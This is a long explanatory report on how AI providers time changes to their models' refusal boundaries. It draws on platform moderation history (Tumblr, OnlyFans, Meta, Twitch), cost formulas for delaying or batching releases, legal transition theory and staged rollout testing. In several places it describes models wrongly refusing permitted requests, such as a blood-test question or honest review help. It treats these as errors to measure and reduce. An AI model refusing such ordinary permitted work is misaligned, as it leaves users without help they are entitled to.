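The first case is the easiest because a developer can usually add restrictions in its own instructions to the model. The second needs some care because the description of users as "adults" is only as reliable as the age check behind it.

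A developer exempt from new refusals would still have to follow the usage policy. Once the provider has banned fake posts, a developer who sells fake posts written by a pinned model breaks the rules. An honest developer benefits from the old boundary only on requests that the policy still allows, and the model's responses to most of those should never have changed. The firm with the kettle tool needs the provider to notice, before the new classifier reaches its product, that a woman who has mixed vinegar with bleach is asking for help, not for a way to make poison gas.

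## What online platforms learned from changing their content rules

Social networks and video sites were changing their rules, and sometimes hastily changing them back, years before ChatGPT existed. They judge what people post, not what a model writes, but they also have to choose between a quick change with more mistakes and a slow one that leaves the old rule running. Journalists, researchers and the companies themselves have documented five changes well enough to compare them:

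| Change | Notice | Enforcement | Measured result | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr bans adult content, December 2018 | 14 days | Automated filter applied to all existing posts | No error rate, but many examples of harmless posts flagged | No quick reversal |
| OnlyFans announces a ban on explicit content, August 2021 | About six weeks, plus two months for old posts | Never enforced | None; some creators left | Withdrawn in under a week |
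| Facebook allows some calls for violence against Russian forces, February 2022 | None | Instructions to human reviewers | Meta stopped tracking reviewers' accuracy | Narrowed after 13 days, partly cancelled after 15 |
| Twitch allows artistic nudity, December 2023 | None | Labels applied by streamers, with moderation | More nudity, both permitted and forbidden; no figures | Withdrawn after two days |
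| Meta loosens its hateful-conduct rules, January 2025 | None | Stricter thresholds for removal, some filters switched off | Far fewer wrong removals in the US; small rises in some harmful content | None |

### What has to change inside the company

When a platform changes a content rule, staff have to rewrite both the public rule and the longer internal guidance that reviewers follow. A single presumption in that guidance can decide many posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans the worst attacks on ethnic and religious groups, but it leaves a post up if it's unclear whether the attack refers to more than half of the group. A post about "lots of" migrants can therefore stay up. In April 2025, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created and funds to review its decisions, asked the company to reverse this presumption. Meta declined in an update to its case page, *Criticism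 of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), because it thought the reversal would restrict legitimate speech. The reversal would have banned every ambiguous post of this kind, possibly without any change to the public rule.

Adding even one slur to the rules takes research. The Oversight Board also asked Meta to treat a Polish term for Black people as a slur, and regional teams began studying how Polish users use it. They have to consider uses other than insults, because Meta allows people to use slurs to describe themselves, in news reports, or to condemn the slurs. These exceptions are much harder to apply than to write. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes a case in which Meta removed a drag artist's video over a slur, although the artist had used the word self-referentially, as the rules expressly allow.

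The reviewers then have to learn the new guidance. Many of them work for outside contractors and decide quickly. Paul and Vengattil (2022), who interviewed Facebook moderators for Reuters, report that those handling posts about the war in Ukraine had an average of 90 seconds per post.

Classifiers trained on an old rule keep applying it after the policy changes. When Xiaohongshu revised its policy, a model trained on the earlier labels lost about twelve points of accuracy. A platform that is loosening a rule can switch off such a classifier, but then it also stops catching posts that are still forbidden.

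Finally, the company has to decide what to do about decisions it made under the old rule. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it wasn't punishing anyone under "policies that no longer exist". Without this review, someone Meta banned in 2023 under a rule it dropped in 2025 could stay banned indefinitely, because nothing would prompt anyone to reopen the case.

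### Rules that changed faster than reviewers could learn them

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Meta told its moderators to allow some posts they would normally remove. According to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald, these included calls for Vladimir Putin's death and for violence against "Russians and Russian soldiers" in the context of the invasion. Paul and Vengattil found that the exceptions applied in Ukraine and 11 other countries, but did not allow calls for Putin's death that were credible or named other targets.

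Meta hadn't announced any of this. Reuters made it public on 10 March, and Russia opened a criminal case against the company. On 11 March Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said the exceptions would apply only in Ukraine. Two days later he told staff that Meta would no longer allow calls for a head of state's death. *Facebook parent Meta now says you actually can't post 'Death to Putin'* (Wagner, 2022) reports that Clegg described the new guidance as making it "explicitly clear" that Meta did not condone violence against Russians in general. For moderators who had read the February instruction, the new guidance was a real change, as were some of the AI providers' "clarifications".

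Meta revised its rules on the war in Ukraine more than half a dozen times in about a month, sometimes from one day to the next. For example, it allowed users in 12 countries to call for the "removal of Russians", then restricted that to Ukraine within a week. Moderators couldn't keep up, and some also had to judge posts in Chechen, Kazakh or Kyrgyz, which they didn't speak. Meta then temporarily stopped tracking whether moderators were applying the rules for the region correctly.

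That was fair to the moderators, since a decision could be right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. But it left Meta without a measure of how well the exceptions were working. Measuring one reviewer's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 checked decisions if the reviewer is right nine times in ten:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

If a supervisor checks 20 decisions a day, this takes a week. Combining all the reviewers' results gives an overall figure in perhaps a day, but doesn't identify the people who have misunderstood the rule. A company that changes its rules daily can't get either figure before the rules change again.

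Acting within two days was still reasonable. Ukrainians were writing about an army that was attacking them, and Meta's ordinary process would have been far too slow. In its report on the Board's recommendations for the second half of 2025, Meta was still evaluating how to treat phrases such as "death to" when people use them against leaders without meaning a threat. Meta made two avoidable mistakes in 2022. It issued an instruction that seemed to cover Russian civilians, and it applied the exceptions in 12 countries when it could justify them in only one. Meta did set an end date of 30 April for the remaining exceptions, so someone had to decide whether to renew them.

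In another case from the same war, Meta moved too slowly. After the bombing of a maternity hospital in Mariupol on 9 March, commenters accused a pregnant survivor, the influencer Mariana Vishegirskaya, of acting. Meta's rule covered claims that the attack hadn't happened, but moderators considered comments like "you're such a good actress" too vague to remove. On 17 March Meta classified her as an "involuntary public person", which let moderators delete the comments, but by then far fewer were being posted.

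The Board found a similar delay during the anti-immigrant riots in the UK in 2024. Meta designated the country a high-risk location on 6 August, after users had posted all three calls for violence that the Board later reviewed. A crisis measure can come too late even if the company writes it in a day, because someone first has to recognise the crisis.

### Applying a new rule to old posts

Tumblr, a blogging site, announced on 3 December 2018 that it would ban adult content from 17 December. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store a month earlier, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recounts in *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*. The removal gave Tumblr a commercial reason to hurry.

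The ban affected many more people than those who posted pornography. Research cited by Fortune (2018) had found that less than 1 per cent of Tumblr's 130 million users (under 1.3 million people) posted it, about 22 per cent viewed it and 28 per cent (about 36 million) came across it unintentionally. Tumblr had good reason to help the people who saw it unintentionally, though a better filter on what people see might have been enough.

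Tumblr ran an automated filter over every existing post. According to ZKM's *Terms of Service Change*, the filter flagged children's book illustrations, a painting of Jesus, ceramic vases and a pair of jeans with LED lights. ZKM, a German art and media centre, calls the filter "catastrophically inaccurate". These examples can't establish an error rate, because people share the absurd mistakes and not the correct decisions, but they do show that Tumblr wasn't ready to apply the filter to years of people's work.

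Running a filter over an archive produces many mistakes at once. Suppose a site has a billion old posts and receives a million new ones a day, nearly all of them harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless posts would make about 10,000 mistakes a day on new posts and about 10 million on the archive. Staff could read many of the appeals against 10,000 mistakes, but 10 million mistakes would overwhelm almost any company.

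Tumblr let users appeal. PhoneArena's *Tumblr announces "adult content" ban that starts in two weeks* describes how flagged posts moved to a page that only their author could see, with a button to contest the decision. But Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Tumblr purges adult content, but users criticise fumbled approach* reports that users had to open each post separately, and that the process worked only on the web or on Android phones. At 30 seconds each, an illustrator with 2,000 flagged drawings would need almost 17 hours to appeal them all.

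The two weeks' notice gave users time to save their work or leave, but it didn't improve the filter. Tumblr could have used the time to check a random sample of flagged posts. If one flagged post in ten was harmless, a sample of 29 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The site's staff applied the automated tools even though they acknowledged that the tools might make errors.

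Sybert (2021), in *The demise of #NSFW*, analysed 238 Tumblr posts about the site's ban on adult content and found that users challenged the owners' right to govern the site as well as the rule itself. The policy's wording made this worse. The EFF complained at the time that it was so broad and confusing that users couldn't tell what they were allowed to post.

OnlyFans, where subscribers pay creators for photos and videos, planned a slower change. In August 2021 it said it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October, and DesignTAXI reports that creators would have had until 1 December to remove old posts. Letting creators clear their own archives would have avoided much of what went wrong at Tumblr, because they know which of their posts are explicit.

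OnlyFans announced the ban because several banks were threatening to cut ties, according to DW, and withdrew it before it took effect, once its banking partners had given assurances. The reversal came less than a week after the announcement, but some creators had already deleted their accounts and moved elsewhere, the Sherbrooke Record reports. Others doubted that the reversal would last, partly because the company said it had "suspended" the change (Fortune, 2021).

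The long notice period allowed OnlyFans to change its mind before any filter had hidden a post, but it still lost creators and goodwill from the announcement alone. If the banks were open to negotiation, the company should have finished negotiating before it told people that their main source of income would end in October. The announcement may have helped it bargain, though only the company and its banks know whether it did. OpenAI's promise of erotica for adults went wrong because, similarly, the company set a date before settling what the change depended on.

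### Twitch and the effect of a new permission

On 13 December 2023 Twitch, a site for live video, lifted its ban on "drawn, animated, or sculpted" breasts and genitals, provided that streamers labelled them. PC Gamer's *Twitch changes its mind about nude art after just 48 hours* explains that Twitch made the change for artists who wanted to show the human figure. Two days later Dan Clancy, Twitch's chief executive, reversed it. According to Kotaku, he said there had been an influx of nudity that the new rules allowed and a small rise in content that broke them.

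Perfect enforcement would not have prevented that influx. Twitch could have tested the rule on every stream from November and found no problem, because streamers had not yet made the content the rule would encourage.

Engadget's *Twitch rescinds policy that allowed 'artistic nudity'* reports that Twitch also rescinded the policy because it worried that AI can produce realistic images that are hard to tell from photographs. This problem was easier to foresee. AI could already produce such images on 13 December, so asking a few moderators to sort examples would probably have exposed it.

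The quick reversal limited the damage, since few artists had probably bought equipment or built an audience around a permission that lasted two days. But streamers kept testing the boundary, for example by using censor bars to suggest they were naked, and the following month Twitch banned implied nudity too, as mxdwn Games reports. Streamers had to follow three rule changes in about three weeks.

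Twitch had better results that year when it asked streamers to label their broadcasts in more detail, for content such as gambling, drugs and violence, and penalised those who mislabelled them. Ofcom analysed more than 3 million streams from March to December 2023 and found that labelling became more accurate. This is one of the few measurements of a platform rule change in operation, though it covers streamers' compliance rather than Twitch's enforcement.

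### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta has published the most about its mistakes. On 7 January 2025 it loosened its hateful-conduct rules to allow more discussion of immigration and gender. It also began shifting its automated systems toward illegal and severe violations, and mostly waiting for a user's report before acting on lesser ones.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many errors until it could improve them. For the rest, it required more confidence before a removal, and sometimes several reviews. Mistaken removals in the US fell by half within a quarter. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75 per cent by August.

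These figures count mistakes, and Social Media Today pointed out that a company removing far less content will naturally make fewer of them. The number of wrong removals is:

mistakes = removals × share of removals that are wrong

In December 2025 Meta first published its "precision", the percentage of removals that were correct. For the third quarter of that year it was over 90 per cent on Facebook and over 87 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was still wrong. Even if the share of wrong removals had halved since December 2024, from 20 to 10 per cent, total removals would also have had to halve for mistakes to fall by 75 per cent. If the share had been close to 10 per cent all along, nearly all of the improvement would have come from removing less. The comparison is rough because the 75 per cent figure covers the US and the precision figures cover the world.

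Removing fewer posts is an improvement if the ones that stay up are mostly harmless. Meta checks this by estimating the *prevalence* of each kind of violation, which is the share of views that go to content its rules forbid. For most kinds, prevalence barely changed in the first quarter of 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 per cent of views, or about one extra view in 10,000.

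Prevalence covers only what the current rule forbids, so it is an incomplete measure after a rule change. If Meta allows an insult that it used to remove, people may see that insult much more often while the prevalence of hateful conduct stays the same. To measure the effect of the new rule, reviewers would also have to judge a sample of posts by the old one.

Meta's own reports contain a second warning about such figures. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, and the company has explained the movements differently each time:

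| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Starting point |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Last of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automated detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

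Each explanation may be correct, but the retraining changed how reviewers labelled the samples Meta uses to measure prevalence, so the figures before and after it aren't comparable. The same thing happened with nudity on Instagram, where prevalence "appeared to increase" by about half at the end of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which may have shifted the later figures again. Nobody outside the company can work out how much of the rise came from the January 2025 changes.

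Meta could have avoided much of this confusion by having the retrained reviewers relabel a few thousand posts that their colleagues had labelled before the training. The difference between the two sets of labels would have shown the effect of the training alone. An AI provider that changes its grading model's instructions during a policy change has the same problem and can solve it the same way.

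Precision has since improved a little, though a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025. Precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

### The Oversight Board's objection to haste

The Board objected mainly to how Meta had decided on its January 2025 changes. It said Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. In April it called on Meta to assess the effects on LGBT people, immigrants and users in poorer countries, and to report back every six months. It also wanted to know whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in countries at war.

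Meta answered that it had assessed the risks beforehand and had accounted for safeguards such as user reports and its other policies, but it has said little more. At the end of 2025, nearly a year after the changes, its official response to the recommendation was still "Assessing Feasibility". Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the risk that moderation limits free expression, and says the company discussed their impact with human rights groups, academics and regulators during 2025.

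The Board's argument holds even if the new rules are good. The Board said they didn't change the outcome of any of the 11 cases it decided that April, and in several of those cases it protected speech that many people would find offensive. Its strongest point is that Meta can't compare the rules' actual effects with the effects it expected unless it wrote those expectations down. If it did, it could have published a summary with little extra effort.

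Meta was more patient with another part of the same announcement. It replaced professional fact-checkers in the US with Community Notes, which users write and rate, but kept them elsewhere. It then asked the Board which countries to leave out of any expansion, and the Board answered in March 2026. Meta could therefore consult before extending a change when it chose to.

### What the public record leaves out

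Researchers can't rely on companies' announcements to learn how often platforms change their rules. The Platform Governance Archive addresses this by saving the documents themselves. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the archive is updated daily and holds community guidelines, terms of service and privacy policies from 18 platforms, including Tumblr, Twitch, Facebook and Instagram. Researchers can compare two versions of a rule and then check whether the company announced the change.

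Public documents record only some of the changes. Meta wrote its first Ukraine exceptions as instructions to moderators, and outsiders learned of them from leaks. A researcher who counted edits to Facebook's public rules that March could have missed most of the half-dozen revisions that moderators were struggling with. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to tell users about significant changes to their terms, but a change in how reviewers interpret the same words may never appear in the public text.

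An archive of AI providers' usage policies would have the same gap, since it would miss any change made only to a classifier.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

A platform that wrongly removes a post can usually restore it, because it still has the post. On the hateful-conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta says that people can appeal most decisions and that it restores content it removed incorrectly. Successful appeals also help the company find its mistakes. When a model wrongly refuses a request, there is no content to restore, and users can rarely appeal an individual refusal. The provider has to look for wrong refusals itself, as Anthropic did when it sampled security-related traffic to compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.

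A wrong refusal usually does a person less harm than Tumblr's filter did when it hid drawings that had taken years to make. But a model's harmful mistakes are harder to undo. Meta can delete a call for violence an hour after somebody posts it and stop most people from seeing it, but a provider can't delete an answer that a user has already copied. So when the possible harm is severe, the case for blocking first is stronger for a model than for a platform.

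A model's mistake can also affect a larger share of cases than a human reviewer's. Suppose a platform adds an exception to a rule and 50 of its 1,000 reviewers misunderstand it. About 5 per cent of the affected posts get the wrong decision, and an appeal will probably reach a reviewer who understands it. If a model misapplies the exception, nearly everyone who makes that kind of request gets the wrong answer, and asking again may not help.

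The same uniformity makes a model much easier to test. A provider can send 500 requests to the new version and get a good idea of how it will treat similar requests from millions of users, but would learn little from testing 50 reviewers about whether the other 950 have read their instructions. An AI provider therefore has less excuse than Tumblr for discovering obvious mistakes, such as a block on a question about a blood test, after launch.

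When a policy changes often, human moderators have to remember which version is in force. A classifier that reads the policy with each request doesn't, but people still have to write the training examples and judge the test results. If the rule changes every few days, some examples will follow Monday's version and some Thursday's, and the model will learn a mixture of the two. A provider can use an emergency instruction or filter in the meantime, but it should leave the rule alone long enough to label the examples, train the model and measure the errors.

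Twitch's experience applies only in part to AI. Many viewers objected to the nudity Twitch permitted because they kept seeing it on a public site, whereas a story a model writes for one adult in a private chat isn't shown to anyone else. A sudden rise in such stories after a ban ends would mostly mean that people wanted them. Grok's edited photographs were different because they often appeared in public replies to the person pictured.

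Demand is still hard to predict in private chats. People who expect a refusal stop asking, so a provider's old logs contain few of the requests that a looser rule will attract. If users send 500 requests a day for help with honest reviews while the model refuses them, they may send 5,000 once it starts to help, and some of the newcomers will try to get fake reviews past the filter. A filter that let through 15 fake reviews a day in testing could then let through many more. The provider needs to check a fresh sample in the first days after it loosens the rule, while it can still reverse the change as easily as Twitch did.

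## A simple way to calculate when to switch

The longer a provider prepares a change in refusals, the fewer mistakes it makes, but the old refusal boundary keeps causing harm in the meantime. A simple calculation can show roughly when more preparation stops being worthwhile. The calculation is an illustration made for this reference, not a method any provider has published.

### The best delay

Let *h* be the harm the old boundary does each day, and *A* the cost of switching at once, with no notice or testing. Preparation reduces that cost over a period *τ* (the Greek letter tau). After τ days about 37 per cent of the cost remains, and after 2τ days about 14 per cent. If the provider waits *T* days, the total cost is:

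C(T) = hT + A·exp(−T/τ)

Waiting one more day adds h to the total and takes about (A/τ)·exp(−T/τ) off the cost of switching. The provider should keep preparing as long as the saving is larger than h. The two are equal when:

T = τ·ln(A/(hτ))

If hτ is at least A, even the first day of preparation does more harm than good, so the best delay is zero.

For the provider that bans posts by invented customers, let the harm from one day's 200 fake posts be 1 unit, so h = 1. Suppose the wrong refusals and broken products from an untested switch would do as much harm as 100 days of fake posts (A = 100), and that τ is 10 days. The best delay is then 10 × ln(10), or about 23 days. The table shows how the best delay changes if the posts do more harm.

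| Daily harm (h) | Best delay | Harm during the delay | Cost of the switch | Total | Total after waiting 23 days anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 days | 23 | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 16 days | 32 | 20 | 52 | 56 |
| 5 | 7 days | 35 | 50 | 85 | 125 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 240 |
| 20 | None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 471 |

Each doubling of the daily harm shortens the best delay by about a week, until the delay reaches zero. Underestimating the harm is the worse mistake because, in this model, the loss from an immediate switch is never more than A, while the loss from waiting has no upper limit. A provider that assumes h is 1 when it is really 10 has a loss of 240 instead of 100, while one that assumes h is 10 when it is really 1 has a loss of 100 instead of 33.

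The same formula applies when the provider loosens a rule. In that case, h is the daily harm from refusing what the policy now allows, such as help with 500 honest reviews, and A includes the fake reviews that a hasty change would let through.

If the provider prepares faster and halves τ to 5 days, the best delay falls from 23 days to 15 and the total cost from 33 to 20. Very slow preparation is a reason not to wait. With τ at 100 days, a day of testing lowers the total cost by at most 1 unit and the day's delay adds 1 unit, so the best delay is zero. The provider may be unable to update the model itself that quickly, in which case a filter or an instruction has to apply the new policy until the model is updated.

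Some of the burden of switching stays the same however long the provider waits. The legal scholar Van Alstine argues in *The Costs of Legal Change* that a change in the law can cause substantial friction whatever its content. People have to learn the new rules, and he adds in *Treaty Law and Legal Transition Costs* that they lose the experience they built up with the old ones. If relearning adds 15 units to the shopkeepers' burden whenever the switch happens, the best date stays the same, because every possible date becomes 15 units worse. But the provider also has to consider whether the change is still worth making.

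### A precedent in software security

System administrators face a similar choice when a software company releases a security patch. If they install it too early, a fault in the patch may crash their systems, and if they install it too late, an attacker may get in first. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) examined 136 entries in a public database of vulnerabilities. Companies later revised or withdrew 20 of the 112 patches they found there (18 per cent). Half of those faults came to light within about 17 days, but one took 500 days.

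Beattie and colleagues advise administrators to install a patch once the expected cost of a bad patch falls to the expected cost of a break-in. They couldn't measure the risk of a break-in, which differs from site to site, so they suggest waiting either 10 or 30 days, the points where the curve of discovered faults bends.

Their rule, to switch when the two costs are equal, doesn't quite minimise the total cost, because the best time to switch depends on how fast the two costs are changing. For the ban on fake posts, the rule gives a switch after about 17 days instead of the optimal 23, but this adds little to the total cost. The error matters more in an urgent case. If h is 50, the rule delays the switch by 1.7 days and the total cost is 169 units, compared with 100 for an immediate switch.

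Waiting helps administrators because other people install the patch first and report its faults. Beattie and colleagues note, half in jest, that the delay would help much less if everyone followed their advice. No one else tries an AI provider's change first, so waiting reduces A only if the provider's staff use the time to test the change or its customers use it to adapt.

### Grouping small changes

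Policy teams often have several changes waiting. Organisations face the same problem with patches. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams model each new patch as a shock to both the confidentiality and availability of a large organisation's systems. A simpler calculation is enough for small changes to refusals.

Suppose each release costs *K* to test and announce, changes become ready at a rate *r*, and each one costs *c* per unit of time it waits. If the provider makes a release at every interval *I*, each release contains rI changes, which have waited I/2 on average. The cost per unit of time is therefore K/I + rcI/2, which is lowest when:

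I = √(2K/(rc))

In one example, a release costs $36,000, two changes become ready each week, and each change costs users $1,000 for every week it waits. The best interval is √(2 × 36,000 ÷ (2 × 1,000)), or six weeks, and each release contains 12 changes. This costs $12,000 a week, half for releases and half for waiting. Weekly releases would cost $37,000 a week. Releasing every 12 weeks would cost $15,000 a week, so the provider can miss the best interval somewhat without losing much.

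An urgent change shouldn't wait for the others. If the next release is four weeks away, a change should go out alone when waiting costs more than $9,000 a week. The formula also leaves out that grouping makes it harder for staff to tell which of 12 changes caused a new fault.

### Where the formula misleads

The delay formula assumes that the benefit of preparation grows smoothly, but it may come all at once. If a single test takes 14 days and would remove 80 of the 100 units, but only once completed, the provider should wait for it when h is below about 5.7 and otherwise switch immediately.

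A provider that doesn't know h should use the average of the possible values, weighted by probability, rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that h is 1 and a 5 per cent chance that it is 200. The average is about 11, so the provider should switch at once, although the most likely value suggests waiting 23 days. For help with biological weapons, even the average is a guess, because it depends almost entirely on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Such harm also doesn't build up evenly from day to day, since one answer may be enough to cause it. The provider should therefore block first and calculate afterwards. The provider hardly needs the formula when harm is severe and obvious, as with Grok's sexualised images of real people.

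Adding up the harms also hides who suffers them. With h at 1, the 23-day delay causes 23 units of harm to shoppers and 10 to developers and ordinary users. An immediate switch would have caused none to shoppers and 100 to the others. An administrator can reasonably weigh a crash against a break-in because the same employer usually bears the losses from both, but a provider weighs one group's losses against another's and has a reason to undercount harm to people who aren't its customers. If it counts only a tenth of the harm to shoppers, the formula gives a delay of 46 days.

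Announcing a delay can increase the harm. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that people may speed up an activity to qualify for the old treatment. If sellers rush to order fake posts and h rises to 3, the best delay falls from 23 days to 12. The provider could prevent the rush by keeping the change secret, but then developers couldn't prepare, and A would fall more slowly.

A provider can switch sooner when a change is easy to reverse, because any mistake lasts for less time. Suppose a faulty update does 10 units of damage a day. If restoring the old version takes ten days, A is 100 and the best delay is 23 days. If it takes two days, A is 20 and the best delay is 7 days. If it takes one day, A is 10 and the provider should switch immediately.

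But a rollback can't take back a dangerous answer a user already has, so that part of A stays the same no matter how quickly the provider can restore the old setting.

### Fuller's case for constant rules

The grouping formula treats a change as just another burden, but the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that frequent changes could defeat the purpose of having rules. INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller* quotes him as saying, "A law that changes every day is worse than no law". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagines a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. The seventh, as listed in the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), is to change the rules so often that people can't guide their actions by them.

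According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), Fuller saw a bond of reciprocity between a government and its people, who can count on it to judge them by the rules it has published. Governing this way treats them as responsible agents who can understand and follow rules. Developers who test a product against a published usage policy rely on a similar commitment.

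Rex's eighth failure is a mismatch between the announced rules and what officials do. Policy lag is one such mismatch, which complicates the case for delay. During the lag, a customer could lose an account for using an answer the model gave. The provider can avoid this by preparing the change in advance and starting the ban on the day the model changes, so nobody has to guess which rule applies.

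The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Fuller that such principles only make law more effective, whatever its purpose. Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, finds that Hart's position shifted between writings. Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for good and bad ends alike. If Hart and Raz are right, constancy is no reason to keep a harmful boundary. Fuller could accept that conclusion, since he objected to changes too frequent for anyone to follow, and a single urgent ban is not frequent change.

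His principles also apply to some parts of an AI system better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he wrote them for general rules that a government enacts, and accepted that "managerial direction" might suit other tasks. A usage policy resembles enacted law, because customers plan by it and can lose their accounts for breaking it. A filter's classification threshold is closer to managerial direction, since nobody can obey or disobey it. A provider should therefore be slower to rewrite its policy than to correct a filter's mistakes, though either change can break a product.

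### Kaplow's case against routine relief

Fuller worried about people who had planned around the old rules. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, thinks protecting them usually makes things worse. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty, and in a 2003 article he compared it to the risk of floods. If the state compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the gains and pass on some of the losses. Likewise, a company will invest too much in a product if it expects relief (such as compensation, an exemption for existing activities or a delay) when the product turns out to be harmful.

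By this argument, a marketing firm that can count on six months' grace after any ban has less reason to avoid inventing customers. Kaplow also rejects the reply that such a firm relied on the old rule. Whether the firm could reasonably expect relief depends on whether relief is normally given, so the expectation can't justify the relief. AI companies have revised their policies often enough that developers should expect further revisions.

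Kaplow considers delay worse than other forms of relief that protect people equally well. Compensation lets the harmful activity stop at once, and an exemption for existing businesses at least keeps new ones out, while a delay lets everyone carry on. He often prefers to introduce part of a reform immediately, because the last steps usually add the least benefit.

The delay formula gives some support to this. Suppose a quick filter can block the 150 most explicit of the 200 fake posts. Daily harm falls to 0.25, so the provider can spend 37 days preparing for the rest, and the total cost falls from 33 to about 12 units. The quick filter is worth using if its mistakes add less than about 21 units to that total.

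Kaplow's argument assumes that the reform is a good one and that people know the policy on relief in advance. He notes that the ideal delay for a harmful reform would be infinite. He also admits that some of his 1986 statements went too far, through "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

Kaplow's objection to relief has a further limit when applied to refusals, because much of a provider's delay isn't relief in his sense. If the model wrongly refuses a shopkeeper's honest product description, the shopkeeper has done nothing that the ban was meant to discourage. Kaplow discusses a similar problem in tax. If a government moves the tax year from July to January overnight, it will tax six months of income twice or not at all, and he accepts that an adjustment can prevent this. Time spent removing wrong refusals is a similar adjustment, but giving extra weeks to companies that sell fake posts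 is relief, so his objection applies to it in full.

Shavell (2008) makes the main reply in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. He imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the pollution rules of the time. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available, and a new factory should have to use it. The old factory would pay the full price of buying and fitting the replacement, but the only gain would be removing the pollution that its present scrubber misses. Exempting the old factory may therefore be best for everyone.

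Shavell argues that the case against relief holds only under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm they cause and so have reason to weigh the benefits of a new scrubber themselves. Usage policies mostly set standards instead, so his argument for relief is relevant to them. But it protects only investments that last and still reduce harm. An age check that a developer built to meet last year's rule is something like a scrubber, but a developer who sells fake posts has no such investment. The argument also doesn't protect habits that people can easily change, such as how often they inspect a tank for leaks or how they word a prompt.

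Even a sensible exemption can last too long. American power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the Clean Air Act's stricter standards with no time limit, and when Shavell wrote, many were still running and produced most of the industry's air pollution. He suggests that such exemptions should expire unless someone shows a reason to continue them. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, say legal scholars have largely neglected the question of who should judge that reason. An AI provider writes the rule, decides how long any exemption lasts and earns fees from the developers who ask for one.

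## Notice, staged release and rollback

Before a provider changes its model's refusals, it should decide which results would make it stop the rollout. Staff who set the limits after seeing the results can usually find a reason to carry on. Software companies deal with this by releasing a change in stages, with a test the change has to pass at each stage.

### A release, step by step

The provider in the kettle example wants to ban posts by invented customers and start helping real customers with honest reviews. The thresholds below are examples for a change like this, where mistakes waste people's money or time but don't kill anyone.

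| Step | What staff do | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the change | Two people label 100 recent borderline requests under the old and new texts | If more than two correct answers differ, treat it as a change, not a clarification |
| Test both sides of the line | Send 300 requests from each of the four groups | At least 95% right on requests whose status changes; no regressions on the others |
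| Run the filter silently | Let it score live traffic without blocking anything | At least 90% of the decisions it would change are intended |
| Release to a small share | Switch a fixed set of accounts to the new filter | Enough accounts to supply 2,300 ordinary requests in about a day |
| Watch for errors | Review blocked requests and suspicious answers | Pause if wrongful blocks reach twice the old rate; stop at the first severe miss the old filter would have caught |
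| Widen or roll back | Move to half of accounts, then all | Widen after 48 hours without an alarm; be able to restore a safe setting within an hour |
| Publish | Explain the change with examples from both sides of the line | 30 days' notice; measured error rates within 30 days after release |

The first step matters because a provider that wrongly calls a change a clarification is unlikely to test it. Labelling real requests gives evidence of whether the change is only a clarification, so the provider doesn't have to decide by arguing about wording. Even if none of the 100 answers differ, though, the new text could still change the answer in about 3 per cent of borderline cases.

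The test requests should come in pairs that differ only in what the rule is about. For example, if the rule bans posts by fake customers, one request could ask for ten cheerful posts about a kettle and the other for ten cheerful posts by customers who don't exist. A filter that declines both has learned to recognise cheerful marketing instead of fake customers. If staff fix a mistake, they need new requests for the next test, because a filter trained on the old ones may pass them without having improved on anything else.

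A silent run, which engineers call "shadow mode", reveals mistakes that staff didn't think to test for. The imperfect update described earlier would treat 915 of the provider's 10,000 daily requests differently. Only 630 of those changes (69 per cent) were intended, below the 90 per cent threshold. Reviewers who read 200 of the changed decisions would estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points, so they would almost certainly catch the problem before it affected a customer.

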